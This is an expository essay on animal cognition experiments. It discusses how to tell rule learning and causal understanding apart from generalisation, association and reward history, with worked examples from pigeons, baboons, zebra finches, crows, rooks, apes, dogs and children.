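The experimenter then has to decide what happens when the pigeon pecks at blue–blue. If that earns grain and blue–yellow earns nothing, the pigeon can learn the new displays one at a time, as it learned the old ones, and after fifty trials nobody can tell transfer from new learning. Its first response to each display avoids this problem, but four new displays give only four first responses, and a bird that pecks at random will get all four right one time in sixteen. A common solution is to scatter unrewarded test trials among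 ordinary ones, but the pigeon may learn that blue and yellow never earn grain and stop pecking at them. Some experimenters instead reward every test trial whatever the animal does. The animal can't learn the correct response from these rewards, but it may learn that any response is rewarded.

Researchers often cite budgerigars as birds that can extend a rule about sound sequences to new sounds. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, object that this evidence came from trials in which correct responses earned a reward, which makes them training trials. The budgerigar study also included proper test trials, but a model without any rule can account for those results.

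The choice of new items matters as much as the reward. *Assessing the uniqueness of language*, a 2016 review of animal grammar experiments, sets two conditions for showing that an animal has abstracted a rule about sequences. The animal must apply the rule to sounds from categories it did not meet in training, and it must tell test sequences that fit the rule from those that break it.

Even new examples can share an unintended feature with the training examples. Gary Marcus and colleagues played 7-month-old infants three-syllable sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB, then tested them on both patterns with new syllables. Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before. But *ManyBabies 3* recounts that the consonants in the ABA sequences also went from voiced (like "b") to unvoiced (like "p") and back to voiced. An infant could have recognised this consonant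 pattern without noticing that the first and last syllables were the same. Marcus's team removed the shared feature in a second experiment, and again 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

### When resemblance is enough

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of stimulus generalisation:

G = e^(−kd)

G is the strength of the response to a new stimulus, as a fraction of the response to the trained one. The psychological distance between the two is d, which depends on how alike they seem to the animal rather than on their physical measurements, and k sets how quickly the response falls off with distance. With k at 0.5, a stimulus one step away produces 61% of the original response, two steps away 37%, and four steps away 14%. Shepard found the same curve across different species and kinds of stimuli, and thought that evolution had built it in because things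 with the same important consequences tend to resemble each other.

An animal can pass a badly chosen test just by generalising according to this law. Suppose a pigeon is learning to choose the larger of two discs, with sizes numbered in equal psychological steps. In training, choosing size 6 is rewarded and choosing size 3 is not. Assume size 6 attracts the bird, size 3 repels it just as strongly, and both effects spread to other sizes according to Shepard's curve. The table gives the attraction minus the repulsion for each disc in two new pairs.

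| Test pair | Larger disc | Smaller disc | Choice by resemblance | Choice by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | 0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47 | 0.37 − 0.61 = −0.24 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 and 6 | 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17 | 1.00 − 0.22 = 0.78 | 6 | 9 |

A researcher who tested the bird only with the pair 7 and 4 would credit it with a rule about size, even though it had not compared the sizes. Testing it with 9 and 6 would reveal the mistake. The subtraction is a simplification, because Shepard's law describes learning about a single rewarded stimulus, and he warned that rewarding one stimulus and not another could give the curve many different shapes.

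Psychologists use the same contrast with people. They infer that someone has learned a rule, such as "the darker, the more likely", if responses keep rising for stimuli beyond the trained one. If responses fall away again, they infer that the person is relying on similarity to the trained stimulus. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, tested how reliable this inference is. People learned about two grey squares, described as minerals, and then judged eight greys. Some participants predicted what each mineral would lead to, while others said which category it belonged to. Earlier research had suggested that people use rules more when categorizing than when predicting outcomes.

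In the first experiment, with 277 people, most of that difference came from how the question was asked. When people were asked about one outcome alone, the share whose responses fell away again was about 20 percentage points higher than when they were asked to weigh one outcome against the other. Yes-or-no answers also gave steeper curves than ratings did. Some real differences between the tasks remained in a second experiment. People treated "not in this category" as roughly the mirror image of being in it, but were less inclined to treat the absence of an outcome as the mirror image of its presence.

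After the same training, people can appear to have learned a rule or to be judging by similarity, depending on how the test is worded. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may either work out the rule only when the question requires it, or have both kinds of knowledge and decide at the test which to apply. Comparisons between species could have the same problem if one species chooses between two stimuli and another responds to one at a time.

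### Learning to learn

Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of small problems. In each, a monkey saw two objects, perhaps a cube and a cylinder, and only one led to a reward. The pair stayed the same for a block of trials, with the objects swapping sides at random, and then a new pair replaced it. According to Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010), in *Structure learning in action*, the monkeys at first took many trials to learn each problem but later chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time.

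Even a monkey that understood the game perfectly would have to guess on the first trial with a new pair of objects. The outcome shows which object is rewarded, so a monkey that has learned how these problems work can choose correctly from the second trial on. It repeats its first choice if that was rewarded and otherwise takes the other object. Harlow called this a learning set. Slowly built associations with particular objects cannot explain a correct choice on the second trial, because the monkey has chosen between those objects only once before.

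An associationist can still answer that the monkeys had learned to respond to a different cue, namely their memory of what they had just picked and whether that choice was rewarded. This may well be right, but such a cue is a relation between a choice and its result that holds for any object. Understanding here means using such a relation with new objects, so the monkeys understood something modest about one kind of problem.

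A rule of this sort can also transfer from objects to places. Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, taught two macaques to reject the object they had chosen on the previous trial and pick the other one on the screen. They then replaced the objects with identical grey squares, and the monkeys had to reject the place they had chosen last. Both did so within the first session. The squares had none of the shapes and colours from training, and training would not have taught the monkeys to change sides, because the objects had appeared on either side at random. Correct choices in the new task earned a reward, however, so the monkeys may have learned some of it during the session. Other transfers fail after much smaller changes. Falcone and colleagues describe baboons that had learned to match pairs of items by whether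 the two were the same or different, but could no longer do it when a gap separated items that had previously touched.

Harlow measured transfer by how fast an animal learns the next problem, whereas the usual measure is whether it answers correctly before any further learning. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025) used both measures in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*. Their baboons saw a coloured letter or number on a touchscreen and chose between two others, one of the same colour and one of the same shape. A bar above the first item meant they should match by shape, and four small pentagons around it meant they should match by colour. Each new phase added one colour and one shape.

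When the second phase began, the ten baboons that got furthest were choosing whatever was new. They scored 62% with the new colour and 71% with the new shape, where guessing would give 50%, so researchers who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the baboons had learned the rule. But their scores on familiar items had dropped to about half in the same block. Over all the phases, when the item to match was familiar and the wrong option contained something new, they were right only 28% of the time on colour and 32% on shape.

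The researchers then simplified the task to a single cue, which signalled that the baboons should not match by colour as usual. Eleven of 22 learned this, after an average of 75 blocks of 64 trials. Given new colours and shapes, they matched by colour whether or not the cue was there. They received a reward on every one of these test trials, whatever they chose, so they had little reason to try hard. In a third experiment with an even simpler choice, the baboons scored at chance with new items.

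The fourth experiment measured relearning. Two groups of baboons learned to pick the identical item when there was no cue and a different one when the cue was present. Both groups learned this with one set of four pictures and then, faster, with a second. With the third set, one group kept the same rule and the other had it reversed. All five baboons that completed the task under the old rule learned the third set, but none of the seven under the reversed rule did so within 90 blocks.

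General practice cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same amount, and memory of particular pictures cannot explain it either, because the pictures were new each time. The baboons had retained something about the cue, though in the earlier experiments they had shown no sign of using it correctly with new pictures. Reboul and colleagues offer four explanations: novelty or a matching picture may have distracted the baboons from a rule they knew; they may have needed much more training to extend it; they may have memorised each combination while growing generally familiar with the cue; or relearning may draw on implicit knowledge and generalisation on explicit knowledge. Their data cannot distinguish between them. Relearning is evidently a more sensitive measure than generalisation, but it reveals less about what the animal has learned.

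### Putting things in order

In transitive inference experiments, an animal learns which item is rewarded in each pair of neighbouring items, then chooses between two items it has never seen together. Three items are too few for this test. If A is rewarded over B, and B over C, then A has always been rewarded and C never has, so the animal can choose A over C from their reward histories alone. Researchers therefore usually train animals on four pairs, rewarding A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offer B against D. B and D were each rewarded in one of their two training pairs, yet rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B.

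On a reasoning account, the animal combines the four pairs into one list, A–B–C–D–E, and uses it to find that B comes before D. In *Transitive inference in animals*, the philosopher Colin Allen describes this list as a single stored representation of the series, from which the animal can tell the order of any pair.

In 1991, von Fersen and colleagues proposed an associative account that does not require a list. In their account, when two items appear together, the losing item gains some of the winning item's value. Suppose it gains a fifth of that value, and an item's own record counts as 1 if choosing it is always rewarded and 0.5 if it is rewarded half the time.

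| Item | Own record | Gained from the item that beats it | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

According to the value transfer hypothesis, B is worth more than D because it has been presented with A. Thomas Zentall tested this in pigeons using two pairs. Choosing A was always rewarded and choosing its partner B never was, while choosing C was rewarded half the time and choosing its partner D never was. These pairs give no basis for ranking B and D, but the pigeons still tended to choose B. Value transfer therefore does happen, and a preference for B over D in the five-item task is not enough to rule it out.

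Association is a less convincing explanation when the list is longer. With seven items, the corresponding test is C against E, whose values differ by only about 0.01 with the same figures, compared with 0.07 for B and D. Defenders of association can still appeal to that small difference. Allen thinks such appeals become implausible at some point, though people will disagree about where. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* (2024), all four hens beat chance over 36 unrewarded test trials. All of them reliably chose B over E, but only two reliably chose B over D and only one C over E. Allen reports that a simple neural network, trained by correcting its errors and holding no explicit list, also did better with items further apart, an advantage many researchers see as the mark of a mental list.

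Better evidence comes from experiments in which reward history and list position predict different choices. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, first showed macaques only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G, so that F was rewarded many times. If choices depended on reward history, the monkeys should then have chosen F over items that ranked above it. The early rewards did not disrupt the monkeys' learning of the full list, and over many sessions they came to expect that an unfamiliar item would beat F. People who were new to the task were briefly biased towards F.

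An earlier experiment tested whether macaques could transfer knowledge of a list between two tasks. In one task, the monkeys had to touch every item on a screen in the right order. In the other, they chose between two items at a time. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, found that learning a list in one task improved performance in the other from the start. A stored order would help in both tasks, and it is hard to see how values built up from rewards alone would explain the whole pattern.

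Both processes may operate in the same animal. Allen describes rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. These rats could still learn the separate pairs but, unlike intact rats, no longer preferred B over D.

An animal taught that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D may form a list and expect B to beat D. This is a reasonable guess based on how such things usually go, not a logical deduction. As Allen points out, nothing about arbitrary shapes or smells implies that they have an order. The experimenter could just as well have gone on to teach that D beats A. A human given the same training could do no better than guess.

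### What the zebra finches heard

Van Heijningen and colleagues trained zebra finches to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB, and to ignore AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA. The intended rule was that a sequence should begin and end with the same sound. They then played two longer sequences that follow the rule, ABBA and BAAB, and two that break it, ABAB and BABA. The finches largely ignored ABBA and BAAB and responded more to ABAB and BABA, which is the opposite of what the rule requires.

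The researchers wondered whether the birds had learned a different rule, to ignore any sequence in which a sound comes twice in a row. That fits all ten sequences. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, offer an explanation with no rule in it. They suppose that an animal does not store the order of what it hears. Each sound leaves a trace, m, which grows towards 1 while the sound is playing and fades towards 0 when it is not:

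- while the sound is present, m′ = r_up × (1 − m)
- while it is absent, m′ = −r_down × m

Here m′ is the rate at which the trace changes, and the two values of r set how fast it grows and fades. When the sequence ends, the animal can use only the strengths of the two traces, and it responds if they resemble those left by rewarded sequences.

Suppose, for example, that both traces start at 0, and each sound moves its own trace halfway to 1 and halves the other. In the sequence ABA, the first A raises the A trace to 0.5. B then halves the A trace to 0.25 and raises the B trace to 0.5. The final A raises the A trace to 0.625 and halves the B trace to 0.25.

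| Sequence | What the birds had learned to do | Trace of A | Trace of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Respond | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| BABA | Nothing (new) | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| BBA | Ignore | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| ABBA | Nothing (new) | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

The first sound of a four-sound sequence adds only 0.0625 to one trace by the end, so BABA is nearly the same as ABA, and ABBA is nearly the same as BBA. The other two test sequences swap A and B, so ABAB is close to BAB, and BAAB is close to AAB. Ghirlanda and colleagues assume that an animal's tendency to respond depends on a sequence's average distance from the ignored sequences minus its average distance from the rewarded ones. With the traces above, this difference is 0.09 for the two rewarded sequences, 0.06 for ABAB and BABA, 0.02 for ABBA and BAAB, and 0 for the four ignored ones. The finches' responses followed the same pattern.

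The rule against repeated sounds makes the same prediction for these four sequences, so this test could not show whether the birds used that rule or relied on fading traces. Van Heijningen's team then retrained the birds on sequences in which repeats did not indicate the correct response. For example, the birds now had to respond to ABBA and ignore BBA. Performance fell sharply, and only two birds reached the required standard, apparently by memorising. The trace model predicts this difficulty, because ABBA and BBA leave almost the same traces. However, the birds might have used the rule against repeats earlier and then failed to find a new one.

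The case for traces rests more on how much else they explain. Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, and their model predicted responses in 68 sets of data with an average error of 5.9%. They fitted the rates of growth and fading separately to each experiment, which made a close match easier to get. The model also explains why some discriminations are so much harder than others. Pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but barely improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. An animal that stored the order would not have this trouble with the second pair, but traces would make it harder, because with the halving used above, the first pair of sequences is five times as far apart as the second.

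The 2017 collection included no experiments on apes, and it did not settle whether songbirds remember order better when the sounds belong to song. It is still hard to show that birds learn rules about sequences. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, from November 2026, reports only modest success, even though budgerigars are often credited with this ability.

### Crows and nested brackets

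Recursion means placing a structure inside another of the same kind, as in the sentence "The mouse the cat chased ran", where "the cat chased" sits inside "the mouse ran". Some linguists have held that only humans can do this. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) trained two carrion crows to peck brackets on a screen in nested order, such as { [ ] }. They then tested the crows on the two pairs that had been on the inside in training, shown together for the first time. Any order earned a reward, so the test could not teach the birds which one the experimenters wanted.

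The crows produced a nested order, as in ( [ ] ), in 80 of 212 test responses (38%), about as often as children of three or four. A bird pecking at random would do so about 8% of the time. Of the other responses, 38 were crossed, as in ( [ ) ], 17 completed one pair before starting the other, and the rest fitted none of these patterns.

Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot think the crows could have done this without any idea of nesting. Lind and Jon-And set out their explanation. All the closing brackets had a border around them and always came last in training, so the crows had learned not to start with a bordered symbol. They would therefore peck the two opening brackets first, for example ( and then [. In training, [ had always led straight to ], so they would peck that next. They had also learned not to peck a symbol twice, so they would finish with ), the only one left, which produces ( [ ] ).

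*Structured Sequence Learning* (Petkov and ten Cate, 2020) describes an experiment in which baboons learned only which symbols went together in pairs. When they saw the first symbols of two pairs and had to choose the partners, they usually chose the partner of the more recent symbol first. This produced a nested order that nobody had taught them.

In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, Liao replied that the borders could teach the crows only to put opening brackets before closing ones. If that was all they learned, they should have produced crossed and nested orders equally often, but they preferred nested ones. This answers the point about borders but not all of Rey and Fagot's explanation, in which the learned step from [ to ] makes nested orders more common.

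Liao and colleagues have a stronger answer from a later experiment, in which they trained the crows with three pairs of brackets and tested them on new combinations. Guessing would give a nested order less than 1% of the time, but the crows produced one in 43% of 1,343 trials. The researchers accept that memory for position could explain the results when a pair was exchanged for one from the same position in the other training list. They rely instead on lists that included two pairs from the same position, where the crows still produced nested orders 31% of the time. They argue that in a list with two outer pairs and a middle one, no opening bracket had been followed directly by its partner in training.

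That is true of the three-pair lists, but the middle pairs had been inner pairs in the earlier experiments, so the crows had already learned to close each of them right after opening it. A crow could open the outer pairs and then the middle one, following their old positions, close the middle pair from habit, and pick one of the two remaining brackets at random. It would then be right half the time, so its score should not be compared with a guessing rate below 1%. But if the crows had relied on these habits, rearranging the outer pairs should have caused more trouble than rearranging the inner ones. The rates of nested orders were 41% and 46%, which is not a reliable difference.

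A more demanding test would train an animal on two pairs of brackets and then give it three. The animal could not work out where the extra pair belonged from the positions or steps it had learned. Liao and colleagues instead trained the crows on three pairs before testing them with three, because even children struggle to extend nesting to a new depth. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) found in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* that human adults can pass such a test, extending nested sequences beyond the depth they had practised.

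## Does solving a new physical problem show a grasp of cause and effect?

The experimenters who taught crows to peck nested brackets chose the order themselves, and nothing in the brackets made it right. But in a physical problem, there is a reason why one action works and another fails. An animal that grasps the reason should still succeed when a problem looks different but works the same way, and should change what it does when the problem looks the same but the cause is gone.

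Suppose a dog has learned to get into the garden by nosing up a black latch. If it understands that the latch holds the gate shut, it should try a white latch of another shape, and it should walk through without touching the latch when the gate is already ajar. If it has only learned that it gets into the garden after nosing the black latch, it should fail to open the white one, and it should nose the black one even when the gate is open. Experimenters have looked for both patterns, often in tasks where food can fall into a hole.

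### The trap tube

Visalberghi and Limongelli reported the first of these tasks in 1994, in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the middle of its floor and a small trap under the hole. The animal can push the food out with a stick from the end farther from the food, but pushing from the nearer end drops the food into the trap.

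Four capuchin monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube with a stick each had 140 trials on a tube with a trap in the bottom, at the centre. Three did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and was right on 95% of the last 60 trials. The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap stuck up from the top and could catch nothing. Rb still pushed from the end farther from the food. In another test, they moved the trap off centre and placed the food so that a push from the farther end would send it into the trap. Rb got the food on only 20% of these trials. The monkey had apparently learned to put the stick into whichever end was farther from the food, regardless of the trap.

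The results from chimpanzees are less clear. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five chimpanzees, and two learned the task. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials, so neither relied on Rb's rule for long. The researchers thought this favoured the view that the two understood cause and effect. But the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that an animal could also pass by always pushing the food away from the trap. Daniel Povinelli's group turned the tube over for Megan, the only one of its chimpanzees to solve the task. She still pushed from the far end on 39 of 40 trials, and the group concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

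### What people do with a harmless trap

If Megan's behaviour shows a lack of understanding, people should behave differently. Psychologists at the University of Redlands in California gave ten students a stick and a series of tubes, each with a chocolate sweet inside. Some tubes had working traps, some had upturned traps and some had none.

| Situation | What the students did |
|---|---|
| Working trap, one safe way out | Chose the safe way in 50 of 50 trials |
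| Harmless trap, sweet nearer one end | Pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials |
| Harmless trap, sweet exactly in the middle | Used each end in 10 of 20 trials |

The students avoided every working trap they could, so they clearly knew what a trap does. Yet when the trap was harmless and the sweet was nearer one end, they nearly always pushed from the far end, as Megan had. They seem to have done this because it moved the sweet the shorter way out. Megan's tube had its trap in the middle, so the food always lay nearer one end, and the push that avoided the trap was also the shorter one. Once the tube was turned over, she no longer had to avoid the trap, but the same push was still the shorter one.

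The same psychologists showed 19 other people two drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One side of the table had a hole where the reward would not fall into it. In one drawing 15 people chose the side without a hole, and in the other 16 did. Most explained that this made them less likely to lose the reward. Avoiding a harmless hole has no disadvantage, and someone who understands falling has a better reason to do it than someone who doesn't.

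So the upturned tube can't show that an animal lacks understanding, and it is rather weak evidence that an animal has it. Either end now delivers the food, so an animal that sees the trap is harmless may use both ends equally, but an animal confused by the tube's unfamiliar look may do the same. Rb's failure with the off-centre trap is much more informative, because following the learned rule there meant losing the food.

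### From one trap to another

Part of the difficulty of the original task lies in using the stick, because apes seem to find it hard to push food away from themselves. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap tube task*, researchers let apes rake the food towards themselves instead. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee then avoided the trap consistently, and only when it worked, but all three failed when they had to push. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues removed the tool. All eight of their chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials, but only one went on to solve two further tasks that had no visual cue in common.

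In *Tubes, tables and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008) tested 20 great apes of four species on two versions of the trap problem. One used a tube, and the other used an open platform with food in the middle and a gap on one side, so that the ape had to move the food the other way. Nearly every ape had 36 trials with each. Twelve solved the platform, eight solved the tube and five solved both. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 4.8 apes to solve both (12/20 × 8), which is close to the actual five. The apes were not reliably better than chance on their first trial with either apparatus, although 19 of them had taken part in trap experiments before.

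A study of 20 animals could easily miss a moderate link between the tasks. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing generalization within and between trap tasks in the great apes*, did find that scores on some trap tasks were correlated. They concluded that apes know something about what traps do to slow-moving, unsupported objects, but perhaps not abstractly enough to see that two different-looking tasks are alike.

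Some birds have transferred better. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton replaced the upturned tube with tubes that each contained a working trap and a decoy. In tube A, the food slid over the top of the decoy. In tube B, it fell through the bottomless decoy and the bird could pick it up. Four rooks started on each tube. Seven of the eight solved their first tube and then the other.

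These rooks were not relying on a feature of one decoy, but they could have succeeded by avoiding the black disc at the base of the working trap in both tubes. The researchers made two more tubes, C and D, in which the old decoys became working traps and no single visible cue could be used to solve both. Each bird had 20 trials with each tube. Only one of the seven birds, Guillem, solved both. Tebbich and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence of sophisticated physical cognition, but allow that Guillem may have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable force.

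New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, have shown the best transfer. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) first describes six crows, three of which learned the trap tube. These three still succeeded after the experimenters removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. They then solved a trap table, where they had to choose between two pieces of food, one behind a hole.

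The three successful crows probably carried something over from the tube to the table, rather than simply avoiding holes or being unusually clever. To check this, the experimenters gave the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube, and none beat chance in 20 trials. If half of all crows could solve the table without help, some of those eight should have done so.

The crows failed on another tube, which had two holes, only one with a base that could hold the food. They had learned to keep food away from a hole, but did not switch to avoiding the base when that became what mattered. Taylor infers that they knew what happens to food at a hole, which they could observe, but did not understand the gravity that makes both the hole and the base important. He also warns that a different test might reveal more understanding, since animals' results vary so much with the task. On the evidence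 so far, the crows meet a modest standard of understanding, because they used one physical relation in situations that looked quite different, though without knowing why it held.

### Dogs and boards

A simpler task, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, is the support problem. Food lies out of reach on a cloth or board that the animal can pull in, while a second piece lies beside another board. In *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) gave 37 border collies this choice, using sausage as the food. Thirteen learned the task within 60 trials. Those dogs then had 12 trials of the original problem mixed with 12 of each of three variations.

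| Condition | The sausage the dog could not get | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lay beside a board | 74.5% |
| Contact | Lay beside a board and touched it | 72.3% |
| Containment | Lay in a cut-out, surrounded by the board but not resting on it | 60.9% |
| Gap | Lay beyond a 12 cm break in the board | 41.7% |

A dog that understood why pulling works should have done well on all four versions. The researchers had worked out in advance what results each possible cue would predict, and height matched the dogs' results most closely. In the original problem and the contact version, the piece of sausage on the board sat slightly higher than the one on the floor. In the other two versions, both pieces were at the same height, and the dogs as a group were no longer reliably right.

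Height does not explain all the results. It predicts 50% success in the gap condition, but the dogs did worse, apparently because they preferred the shorter of the two boards. Three dogs did well on containment and may have used a different cue, perhaps the yellow of the board behind the sausage. The group also improved over the 12 containment trials while getting worse on the original problem, which suggests that the dogs were giving up one cue and trying another.

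In a 2011 experiment, dogs solved the original problem from the start, apparently without needing to learn it. Müller and colleagues suspect that those dogs had learned it during preparation, when they practised pulling a board and repeatedly saw food lying on one before eating it. In the new experiment, a screen hid the food during practice, and the dogs initially chose correctly 50% of the time. A correct response on the first test trial may therefore depend on earlier trials that researchers didn't count as training.

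### The crow and the pitcher

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In 2009, rooks in Cambridge did much the same to reach a worm floating in a narrow tube (Scientific American, 2009). Researchers have since given several species a choice between a tube of water and a tube of sand, or between objects that sink and objects that float. The birds often come to choose the water and the sinking objects.

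Crows could learn to drop stones into water rather than sand by simple association, because each stone dropped in water brings an immediate reward of a kind by moving the food a little nearer. But *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) reported that crows learned which objects worked but could not learn an arbitrary link between an object and food. Some also threw useless objects aside before seeing what they did to the water. The researchers argued that association alone could not explain these results. The results do count against the idea that crows learn any pairing equally well. But an animal may find causal links easier to learn without understanding the cause, just as rats readily link a taste with sickness without knowing anything about poisons.

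Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind reanalysed the published experiments in 2017 and questioned how researchers had counted successes. Suppose a bird guesses on its first five trials and is right on the next fifteen. It will score about 17 out of 20, far above chance, even though it knew nothing at the start. Ghirlanda and Lind estimated each bird's starting preference separately from its improvement. They found good evidence of trial-and-error learning in many tasks and of an initial preference in only a few. They concluded that the experiments had not yet demonstrated causal understanding, and that ordinary learning could explain both the successes and the failures.

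Even a perfect first choice would be hard to interpret, because the objects that raise the water are also the ones that have led to food. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*, found a way to separate these two properties. They gave 184 children, aged 4 to 11, objects to drop into water that held a floating token. The children could exchange the token for stickers.

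| | Token came within reach | Token stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Object raises the water | Ordinary tube | The tube leaks, or a smaller tube inside it holds the token |
| Object does not raise the water | The experimenter adds water or lowers the rim | Ordinary tube |

Each child tried all four combinations once, dropping in five objects each time. The children then chose objects to use in a new, ordinary container. They made all six comparisons before dropping any objects into it, so they could not learn from the results. The key comparison was between an object that had raised the water without earning a token and one that had earned a token without raising the water.

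The 4-year-olds' choices fitted no pattern. By age 8, function predicted the children's choices better than reward did, and from age 10, function alone was the best predictor. Still, only about 38% of the oldest group chose almost entirely by function, and hardly any child of any age chose almost entirely by reward. Many children seem to have used a mixture of the two, or no consistent approach.

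New Caledonian crows faced a similar choice in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*. They first had 30 trials in which choosing a floating object earned food and choosing a sinking one never did. Given an ordinary tube, they preferred the floating objects over the first five trials. That looks like learning from reward, but the comparison with children is hardly fair. The children had used each kind of object in one short trial, while the crows had learned over 30 trials that the sinking objects, which were now the useful ones, earned nothing. The crows might also have understood the tube but failed to resist an object that had just been earning them food. They learned to choose correctly within 30 trials, so the earlier rewards did not influence their choices for long.

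### Sudden solutions

All these tasks allow an animal to learn gradually. Köhler thought that his chimpanzees, faced with the hanging banana and the box, had used insight instead. At first they jumped for the banana and couldn't reach it. One of them, Sultan, gave up jumping and paced about. He stopped in front of the box, pushed it towards the banana, climbed up and jumped, all within a few seconds. This looked like insight because the solution came all at once and in the right order, as though Sultan had seen how the parts of the scene fitted together.

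In 1984 Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons the same problem. They separately taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot, which moved from place to place, and to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also let the birds learn that jumping and flying at the banana achieved nothing. No bird pushed a box towards the banana during training. Then the experimenters hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else.

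The birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box and stretched towards the banana. Then they pushed the box until it was under the banana, climbed up and pecked the banana, all within about a minute. Birds with different training failed. Those that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not move the box into place, and those that had learned to push without a target pushed it about aimlessly.

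Epstein explained the performance without appealing to insight. When a response stops working, other responses that used to work come back, so a bird that can't reach the banana starts pushing the box. It pushes towards the banana because its training with the green spot carries over to another object that matters to it. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the same scene in which it learned to climb. Each action sets up the cue for the next, so the bird doesn't need a plan for the whole sequence.

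So a sudden, correct and new sequence does not by itself prove that the animal worked out the solution beforehand, though Sultan may have done so. Nobody had trained Sultan in the separate steps, but an adult ape caught in the wild would have spent years climbing on things and moving them. Combining old skills may also be compatible with insight, since people can only solve such problems with skills they already have. It is more useful to ask whether the animal can adapt the solution to new situations. An animal that understood what the box was for should also use a log of the right height, and should leave the box alone when the banana hangs low enough to reach.

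### Can a more powerful kind of association pass?

Trap-tube experiments mostly guard against narrow associations, such as a link between a black disc and lost food. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, the philosopher Marta Halina argues that a richer kind of association could pass the standard causal tasks. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call it unlimited associative learning, and they think nearly all vertebrates have it, along with some arthropods and some relatives of the octopus. They propose it as a marker of consciousness. It combines several abilities:

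- The animal can learn about a new compound stimulus as a whole, for instance that a red circle means food when neither redness nor roundness does.
- It can learn new sequences of movements in the same way.
- It can link events that are separated in time.
- It can build one association on another. If a bell already predicts food, a light that predicts the bell will come to draw a response too.
- It can change the value it gives to something it has learned about when the results change.

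The learning is "unlimited" because these abilities allow a practically endless number of associations. But many things happen to occur together, and most of these pairings are useless to know. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that the animal handles this by building an internal model of its surroundings that constantly predicts what it will sense. The animal learns when a prediction is wrong, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but it gives more weight to errors from sources that have proved reliable.

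Halina applies this to the rooks. Young crows and rooks spend much of their time handling solid objects, which fall when unsupported and don't pass through each other. Colour is a poor guide, because barriers come in many colours. A model that tracks reliable patterns should therefore represent support and solidity and give little weight to black discs. A rook with such a model would expect food to fall where the floor stops, even in an unfamiliar tube. On this account, Guillem could have solved all four tubes by association, and so could any animal that transferred a solution between tasks that looked different.

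The argument explains Guillem's success better than the other six birds' failures, since they had presumably handled plenty of solid objects too. Halina acknowledges that the failures are the puzzling part on this view, and mentions that the tubes may be too unlike anything in a rook's normal life. This could be true, but it weakens the explanation. An odd-looking tube should not be much of an obstacle if ordinary experience teaches an animal about support in a form it can use anywhere. If the knowledge only works in natural settings, it is less clear why Guillem succeeded. A simple habit of avoiding the disc fits the other six birds more easily.

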